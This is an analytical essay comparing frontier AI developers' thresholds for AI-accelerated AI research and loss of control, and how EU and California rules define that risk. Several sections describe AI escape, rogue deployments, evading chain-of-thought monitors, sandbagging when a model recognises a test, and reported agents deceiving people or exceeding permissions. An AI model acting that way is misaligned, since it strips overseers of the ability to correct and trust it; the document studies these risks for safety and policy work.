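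Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It reached this figure by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 times from more computing power, 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms, and 3 times from improvements made after the main training run. The threshold was two years of growth at this rate within one year, for the world's most capable model. That is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

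The figure of 3 was an informal estimate, and the threshold depended heavily on it. Without it, the baseline would have been about 12-fold growth a year, and a 1,000-fold increase would have amounted to 2.8 years of normal progress instead of two.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the number with the phrase "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of the researchers who improve them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement, which is much harder to double.

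The threshold's current wording dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. Anthropic must compare this progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy's changelog says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

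OpenAI uses a multiplier of 5 in the lagging indicator, one of the two indicators for its Critical level of self-improvement. A model meets it by causing a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and it must sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generational improvement. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that the 2024 pace was about 20 weeks per generation.

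Google defines its "ML R&D acceleration level 1" without a numerical multiplier. A model reaches this level once people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google recommends security level 3 on RAND's scale for such models, one level below its recommendation for full automation.

| Threshold | Multiplier | What has to speed up | Baseline | How long | Must AI be the cause? |
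|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 2 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 | One year | Implied |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 | Overall AI capabilities | Expected rate and fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | Unspecified | Plausibly, in substantial part |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging half) | 5 | Time taken by a generational improvement | 2024 | Several months | Yes |
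| Google, acceleration level 1 | None | AI progress | Historical rates | Unspecified | Yes |

### From double progress to nine-fold labour

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth. Anthropic illustrates this with a baseline in which computing power and algorithms each improve three-fold a year. The arithmetic can be taken further, to find out how much more work researchers would have to do:

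1. At the baseline pace, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year.
2. At double the pace, it grows as much in one year as it used to in two, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.
3. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the rest, which is 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold.
4. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to make three years of progress in one. Their pace has to triple.

The required speed-up in algorithms is larger than the overall speed-up because computing power does not contribute to the acceleration. The required speed-up would be smaller if algorithms already accounted for more of the progress. With the figures from Anthropic's 2025 policy, algorithmic progress would have to become about 2.7 times as fast, counting improvements after training as algorithmic.

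The last step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling the amount of research labour does not double the pace of discovery. Economists often describe such a process with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the formula is:

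pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Doubling either labour or compute for experiments raises the pace by about 41%, and doubling both doubles it. "Labour" here means the amount of work researchers get done with AI's help. To triple the pace without more compute, labour has to rise nine-fold, because the square root of 9 is 3. This is the same as an uplift of 9 for every researcher.

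The same formula shows how much Anthropic's April clarification mattered. If researchers became only twice as productive, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast, far short of double.

### Cotra's ten-fold estimate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, made a similar calculation in November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She estimated that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up at Anthropic and AI's share of it were both uncertain. Squaring those figures gives a 4-fold to 9-fold rise in labour.

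Cotra's final estimate is about 10-fold because new ideas get harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for this. But the number of human researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more uplift after several months than it did at the start just to keep progress at its new pace.

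The required uplift can rise quickly. Suppose that research effort (labour and experiment compute combined) had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, a year's worth of easy ideas runs out in four months, so effort has to double every four months. If experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate, the required uplift rises from 9 to 36 within six months. If algorithms improve only twice as fast, it rises from 4 to 8 over the same period.

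Cotra's 10 is therefore near the lower end of what these assumptions produce. She calls the figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. A multiplier of 10 can be pictured as a researcher who does ten days of work in every calendar day. Cotra warns against picturing every researcher as a team of ten instead, because ten people working side by side do not get ten times as much done.

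The result depends on four assumptions. Two of them are how much of normal progress comes from algorithms and how fast ideas get harder to find. The first determines whether the pace of algorithmic progress has to double, triple or rise even more. On the second, Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The example above fits that estimate, since software improves three-fold a year while effort doubles. If ideas get harder to find more slowly than the example assumes, the required uplift also rises more slowly.

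The assumption that labour and compute matter equally has a larger effect. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 4.3 times as much labour if labour had an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and 81 times as much if it had an exponent of 0.25. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that a shortage of computing power was already delaying experiments, so a great deal of extra labour would not speed things up enormously. This favours a lower exponent for labour, and so a higher required uplift.

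The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, for example through better-chosen experiments. If every improvement needed a fixed amount of experimentation, there would be a limit to progress that extra labour could not raise. A doubling of progress without extra compute would then be evidence against that limit, not evidence of enormous uplift.

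### From researcher uplift back to progress

A developer usually has to make this conversion in the other direction, starting with some evidence of how much faster its researchers work and estimating the effect on progress. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher giving a personal view, did this for Anthropic in July, after the company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

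Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. A Cobb-Douglas formula with code and other work as the two inputs then gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The figure stayed between roughly 2.75 and 2.9 when Kwa varied how easily one kind of work could substitute for the other. It fell to around 2 in a version that assumed AI helps less with high-stakes code and writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job.

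Kwa converted uplift into overall progress using a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa's 3.5 is lower than the 9 calculated above mainly because Kwa applied the formula to overall progress in a single step. Cotra first excluded the progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not increase. If Greenblatt's exponents applied only to algorithms, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take an uplift of about 7.4. A developer that reports an uplift of 4 could therefore be above or below Anthropic's threshold depending on which conversion it uses, so it should publish the conversion along with the uplift.

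### Why 2-fold and 5-fold are not on the same scale

If both companies measured effective compute, with a baseline of 9-fold growth a year, OpenAI's multiplier of 5 would be far more than two and a half times as demanding as Anthropic's multiplier of 2. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year, while five times the pace would mean about 59,000-fold growth. With equal exponents and no faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast to reach OpenAI's threshold, which would take 81 times as much labour.

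But the two companies use different units. Anthropic asks how fast overall capabilities are improving, which can be measured in points gained per year on an index that combines many benchmarks. "Twice as fast" is meaningful on such an index only if a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

OpenAI measures the calendar time that a generational improvement takes. Generations vary in size, so a company could appear to be speeding up just by releasing smaller improvements more often. OpenAI guards against this by requiring "equivalent progress", but it does not say how to establish that two improvements are equivalent, so it is hard to measure whether a company has reached the threshold.

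The baselines differ too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Most of OpenAI's baseline year therefore falls in the faster period. On that index, five times the pace after April 2024 would be about nine and a half times the pace of the previous two years.

### How much progress passes before OpenAI's line trips

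The lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level requires the faster pace to last for several months. If that means six months, AI would make 6 × 5 = 30 months (2.5 years) of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the threshold. At one generation every four weeks, that would include about six successive improvements as large as the step from o1 to o3. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year at the baseline pace, it would grow 243-fold in those six months.

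Interpreting "several months" as a shorter period reduces the delay but does not remove it. Three months at five times the normal pace is still equivalent to 15 months of progress at the normal pace.

These figures leave out the time research would probably take to speed up from its normal pace to five times that pace. If the pace rose steadily from 1 to 5 times normal over a year, it would average 3, and that year would bring three years of progress. Another six months at 5 times normal would add 2.5 years. By the time the threshold was met, 18 months after the acceleration began, AI would have made as much progress as in 5.5 years at the 2024 pace.

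OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical level. If the lagging indicator is met first, the halt will come after the period when it was most needed. Faster progress also makes it harder to build safeguards in time. A security project that takes three months would normally have to protect against models three months more advanced than today's, but at five times the pace, those models would be ahead by 15 months of normal progress.

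OpenAI can reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, because a superhuman research-scientist agent would be enough on its own to reach the Critical level. That criterion would avoid the delay if OpenAI recognised such an agent promptly, but not if AI sped up research five-fold while people were still needed for a few important tasks.

Anthropic's lower multiplier reduces the delay, since six months at double pace is one year of progress. The word "expect" in its threshold can remove the delay altogether, because Anthropic can act before the faster pace appears in its results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. However, outsiders find it harder to check a decision based on a forecast. Google words its level in the past tense, so a model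 cannot reach it until progress has already sped up.

### The baseline period

Earlier wordings of Anthropic's threshold compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024. Progress on Epoch AI's index was almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A company that used this index with a baseline ending in early 2024 could have come close to a multiplier of 2 before AI was doing much AI research.

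The current wording prevents this by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress without significant AI help. However, an unusually good period in the past then raises the baseline for years afterwards. Someone must also decide when AI's help became significant. If a company sets that date too late, the baseline includes some AI-assisted progress and the multiplier looks smaller.

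METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these choices can change the multiplier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found a multiplier of 1.9 by comparing progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. A comparison with the two years before April 2024 would give about 3.6, if Anthropic's models had followed the same trend as the best models overall.

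The multiplier also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's 2025 threshold referred to the world's most capable model, but the current one does not specify which developers' progress counts.

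Counting a company's unreleased models can raise the estimated multiplier, because they reflect progress the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An outsider who saw only released models would be further than the company from concluding that the threshold had been crossed.

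### The averaging window

When progress is averaged over a short window, a single good model can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and one exceptional model adds 6 more. Progress is then 2.7 times the normal pace over the three months around the model's release, 1.4 times over a year, and 1.2 times over two years.

A long window avoids that mistake but reacts slowly. If the pace doubles and stays there, an average over the past 12 months gives a multiplier of 1.5 after six months and reaches 2 only after a full year, when AI has already made two years of progress at the old pace.

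Anthropic sets a minimum length for the baseline but none for the faster period. This lets the company act quickly, but it also lets the company choose the window after seeing the data. A developer could prevent this and still act quickly by fixing two windows in advance. A multiplier of 2 over three months would prompt a closer assessment, and a multiplier of 2 over a year would count as crossing the threshold even if the developer could not fully explain it.

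### Attribution to AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently driven by reasoning models. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a new technique, not evidence that AI had taken over research. A company might also speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more chips. These changes can make AI more dangerous, but they are less likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic wants its threshold to capture the start of a process in which better AI helps build still better AI faster.

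Its attribution clause is met if it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This fairly low standard of proof is sensible because a company cannot rerun the year without AI. If the clause required proof, uncertainty about the cause would always count against finding that the threshold had been crossed.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). At a multiplier of 1.9, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a multiplier of about 1.7. As worded, Anthropic's threshold would be met at a total multiplier of 2, because 80% is clearly a substantial part of the acceleration. If the threshold required AI to double the pace by itself,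 the total would have to reach 2.25 at that share.

Anthropic also compares progress with what it would expect without AI's help, so when computing power grows rapidly, total progress must be faster to reach the threshold. Kwa considered a company whose computing power grows eight-fold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. By the time AI's contribution alone reached two-fold, research would be running 5.1 times as fast. Capabilities would not necessarily improve 5.1 times as fast, since some of the extra effort would go into finding harder ideas. But safety teams would have to keep up with all of the acceleration, including the part due to computing power.

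The opposite case is a company where AI does most of the research but progress has not sped up. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI doubles it back to normal. AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened without it, but the observed multiplier is 1. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case does not meet the threshold, reasoning that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, progress may well continue at the same rate. That is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts, but if new chips arrived, the pace could double within months at a company that had never met the threshold.

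## Setting capability levels for loss of control

The earliest threshold for loss of control was a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. To do this, a model would have to move its weights to a computer outside its developer's control, find a way to pay for that computer, and keep the copy running when people tried to shut it down. In March 2023, ARC Evals (renamed METR that December) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for this ability and found that neither had it.

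Self-replication was an attractive threshold because, unlike most diffuse risks, it involves a clear event. A copy is either running outside the developer's control or not. Anthropic's original policy, published that September, made the ability to self-replicate a trigger for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic withdrew that trigger in October 2024. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not call for the next tier of protection. Self-replication is also a poor guide to danger. A model that could rent a server might do little harm before someone found it and switched it off. Inside a company, a model already has computers paid for and access to important systems, so it could sabotage work there even if it could never survive outside.

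Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint based on the same two-to-eight-hour software tasks that it used to rule out that a model had reached its entry-level research threshold. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

Models soon surpassed the checkpoint. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at the leading companies were completing software projects by early 2026 that would take experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. The checkpoint was no longer useful for identifying which models needed closer study, and Anthropic's current policy does not include it.

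It also measured programming, which is the wrong skill for this purpose. METR found the same agents significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating what an opponent would do. An agent would need those abilities to escape human control, and a programming test provides little evidence of them.

### Google's stealth level

Google tries to set its level directly by those abilities. Its earlier thresholds covered instrumental reasoning, which means working out what would help to achieve a goal. For example, a system might work out that it cannot finish a task if someone shuts it down. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes these thresholds as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

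In April 2026, Google replaced its earlier levels with a single level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it is working in. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

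The definition still refers to the model's instrumental reasoning, so what Google looks for has changed less than the new name suggests. The main change is that Google now classes the level as "tracked", a category for significant but not severe harm. In the misalignment part of its framework, Google reserves the severe category for its thresholds on automated AI research.

Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from sensitive internal uses such as building security systems. If that risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces while working on a problem). Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to sensitive internal use, but it can develop the model further without this finding.

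The wording "cannot rule out" means that a model can reach the level because testers have doubts, which is sensible when proof might arrive too late. But it also makes the result depend on the testers. One team might be satisfied after the model fails a few attempts at stealth, while a more careful team testing the same model might still have doubts and therefore have to act. A developer using this wording should state in advance which tests would be enough to rule the danger out.

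### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI published its tiers for loss of control in May 2026. Developers now have legal reasons to define such tiers, even though the science is immature. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, point out that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both oblige developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control risks.

Each of OpenAI's tiers combines a level of skill at ordinary work with a level of skill at avoiding detection:

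| Tier | Skill at work | Skill at avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives people only in narrow scenarios and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

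OpenAI's top tier, Tier 3, includes a form of the 2023 survival test. One of its examples is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures", which is much harder than setting up a copy that nobody is looking for.

The two skills may not improve together, and METR's findings suggest that in early 2026 they had not. OpenAI gives no rule for a model that works like an expert but hides its actions badly, which makes it too capable for Tier 1 and too easy to catch for Tier 2. It would be clearer to score the two skills separately and base the tier on skill at avoiding detection, because people can still stop a very capable model if they can see what it is doing.

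The tiers also have little direct effect on what OpenAI must do. The company calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Its general rule for all risk categories is not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

### Anthropic's high-stakes threshold

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how people use a system as well as on what the system can do. It has four parts:

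1. People rely heavily on the system.
2. The system has extensive access to sensitive assets.
3. It has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and to conceal what it is doing.
4. Together, these make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies. A system that writes training code could influence how its successor behaves, and one that helps with safety research could distort the evidence about whether that successor is safe. The catastrophe might come years later and involve a different model. The definition includes concealment because, as Anthropic notes, irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, since people could usually repair damage they knew about.

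Including use in the threshold is practical because a company can check its own records to see which systems an AI can change and how much of its work people review, while stealth is much harder to measure. But Anthropic does not define "highly relied on" or "extensive access". A more exact version could name particular permissions, such as changing training code without human review.

A company could also cross this threshold by giving an existing model more work, which a test before release would miss. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this problem by requiring a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has already analysed.

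### One model and three thresholds

Suppose a company has a model that does software projects as well as an expert does. It writes most of the company's code and can change the programs that train and test its successor. When testers tell it to get around basic oversight, it usually succeeds, but chain-of-thought monitoring catches it. Nobody has seen it act against the company's interests.

| Situation | Google's stealth level | OpenAI's tiers | Anthropic's high-stakes threshold |
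|---|---|---|---|
| The model as described | Probably crossed | Between Tiers 1 and 2 | Crossed |
| The company removes its access to training and testing systems | Probably crossed | Between Tiers 1 and 2 | Probably not crossed |
| The model becomes able to evade chain-of-thought monitoring | Crossed | Tier 2 | Crossed |
| Testers find signs of bad intent | Probably crossed | Between Tiers 1 and 2 | Crossed |

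The model crosses Anthropic's threshold despite its good behaviour because the definition concerns what it could do "if directed toward this goal". Google's and OpenAI's definitions also concern ability, so evidence of bad intent would not make the model cross any of the three thresholds.

A model's inclinations do affect how a developer responds once the model reaches a capability level. Google can accept the risk from a model at its stealth level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make significant harm a material risk. The model's good record could then be enough to avoid extra safeguards. Anthropic also counts evidence about a model's inclinations, as one part of a wider argument that the model will not commit sabotage.

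Treating ability and intent separately is reasonable because a model's inclinations may change with further training or differ in untested situations. A threshold based on intent could therefore miss a dangerous model that had behaved well so far. But once the two are separated, the decision about safeguards depends on how far a developer can trust the model's good behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

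A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, or follow rules that it would break in real work. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its systems will always meet its recommended standard for high-stakes settings, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. In OpenAI's tiers, a model that can understand, when prompted, that it is being evaluated is an example of Tier 1, the lowest.

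Suppose a model breaks important rules in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and in none of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see violations in only 0.5% of them, a tenth of the true rate. If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.05%, and the new version will look ten times safer even though it behaves the same in real work.

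A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently because of it, so a high recognition rate is a reason to give less weight to good results but is not evidence of bad intent. Bad results remain informative, especially if the model misbehaved despite suspecting that someone was watching.

Hidden ability is often easier to discover than hidden intent. If a model writes excellent code for its users but fails a coding test, the testers know something is wrong. Comparing test results with everyday work does not work well for stealth, because people don't normally ask a model to hide its actions from them. Stealth, which is central to Google's and OpenAI's definitions, is therefore one of the hardest abilities to confirm from everyday work.

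Training causes a similar problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. More broadly, Cotra says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

One alternative is to study what models do in real work. In its 2026 assessment, METR gave little weight to tests of inclination and staged demonstrations, and looked at incidents from company reports and its own challenge tasks. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Agents can commit a lot of smaller misbehaviour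 without taking such extreme actions, so a developer that reports no sign of bad intent should say which kind it means.

Even if a model completes 3,000 independent tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A company that gave the model a million similar tasks a day could then have about 1,000 incidents a day. The true rate could be higher still if some incidents during the 3,000 tasks went unnoticed.

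The quality of monitoring therefore matters a lot. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to evade the monitors. This holds only while models need to write down their reasoning and what they write reflects what they are doing. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

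### METR's proposal for public evidence

If tests cannot settle whether a model has crossed a line, outsiders need to see the other evidence that a company holds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and publish evidence on three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.
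- **Control:** whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **AI research acceleration:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

The subjects depend on one another. Few incidents are reassuring only if training has not taught models to conceal incidents and monitors would catch most of them. A finding that monitors work well may soon be outdated if research is speeding up.

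METR had already tried a similar approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed each company's internal use of AI instead of testing one model before release. This suits loss of control better, because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone outside can use it. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep working on their own without anyone at the company knowing or agreeing. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try to start one, and whether safeguards would stop them.

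The pilot also showed how much voluntary assessment depends on the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the release of its confidential information. They could also remove such information from the report, and METR disclosed removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant. It takes no payment for its assessments but needs good relations with companies to get access.

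Terms differed even between reviews of the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could still remove confidential information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information.

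Critics of a disclosure-based system can object that publishing evidence doesn't oblige a company to act on it. Cotra in effect replies that enforcement would be premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. Both points have force, and one way to address them is to turn the questions in METR's pilot into thresholds. The thresholds would be whether agents could start a small rogue deployment, hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running while the company made every effort to shut it down. METR judged in early 2026 that agents could plausibly do the first but not the other two, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

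## How European and Californian rules define loss of control

METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to share their evidence. European and Californian rules already require developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models and to report some incidents, but the two sets of rules define that risk very differently.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a statute, so it binds developers whether or not they agree to it.

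### The European definition

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and AI that creates or improves AI systems by itself. The European rules therefore treat automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control.

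The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must always assess loss of control, along with three other risks. They therefore don't have to decide whether loss of control meets these criteria.

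The hardest word to apply is "reliably". Suppose a model shuts down 999 of every 1,000 times it is told to. That may be good enough for a company running 20 copies, but a company that tried to shut down 100,000 copies would have about 100 still running. The Code gives no acceptable failure rate, so each developer has to set one in its own risk tiers.

For many risks, the Code lets a signatory use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It does not allow this for loss of control, so a signatory cannot avoid measurable tiers by arguing that the science is immature. OpenAI's three exploratory tiers are one attempt to meet the requirement.

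Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. When judging whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, they must fix the problem before they continue developing, selling or using the model.

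### The Californian definition

SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Its main concept is catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
2. More than 50 people would die or be seriously hurt, or property losses would exceed $1 billion.
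3. The harm would arise from a single incident.
4. In that incident, a frontier model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

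SB 53's category of evading control is narrower than the European Code's definition of loss of control. Suppose hospitals come to depend so heavily on a model that nobody dares to switch it off, even after it starts making dangerous mistakes. People have arguably lost the ability to shut it down, which is enough to meet the Code's definition. But the model has not evaded anyone's control, so the case would not fit that part of SB 53.

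| Element | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A frontier model evades the control of its developer or user |
| How severe it must be | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses |
| Single incident required? | No | Yes |
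| Does a near miss count? | Yes, as a reason to reassess the risk | Only for some kinds of deception by a model |
| Who sets the capability threshold? | The developer, within rules on its form | The developer |
| What the developer must report | Serious incidents, usually within 2 to 15 days, and risk reports on its models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
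| Maximum fine | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act, not the Code, sets the European penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported both limits on fines. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million, 900 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also require safeguards or ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

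### Reporting and near misses

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The Code sets no separate deadline for loss of control, so a model that briefly resisted shutdown and did no damage might not lead to an incident report.

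It could still count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss seriously weakens the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the developer must update its report on that model and give the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The same applies to near misses involving similar models, so an escape at one company may oblige a competitor to reassess its own model.

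California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which could mean more than $1 billion in property losses with nobody hurt. Only the fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to produce it does not count.

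Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries.

### What the single-incident rule leaves out

The single-incident rule makes sense because, without it, almost any very popular product could count as posing a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer be limited to disasters. If a billion people used a model, and it contributed to one serious injury a year for every 10 million users, it would contribute to 100 serious injuries a year through unrelated accidents, twice California's figure.

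The rule works less well for harm that builds up slowly. SB 53 does not define "incident", which matters in the following cases:

- **One escape, many thefts:** a model evades its developer once and then steals $40 million a month for 30 months. The total is $1.2 billion. If the escape is the incident, all the thefts arise from it and the harm is large enough. If each theft is a separate incident, none comes close.
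- **Many escapes:** 30 copies of a model escape from 30 companies at different times, and each steals $40 million. The total is the same, but it is hard to call this one incident, even if the same flaw caused every escape.
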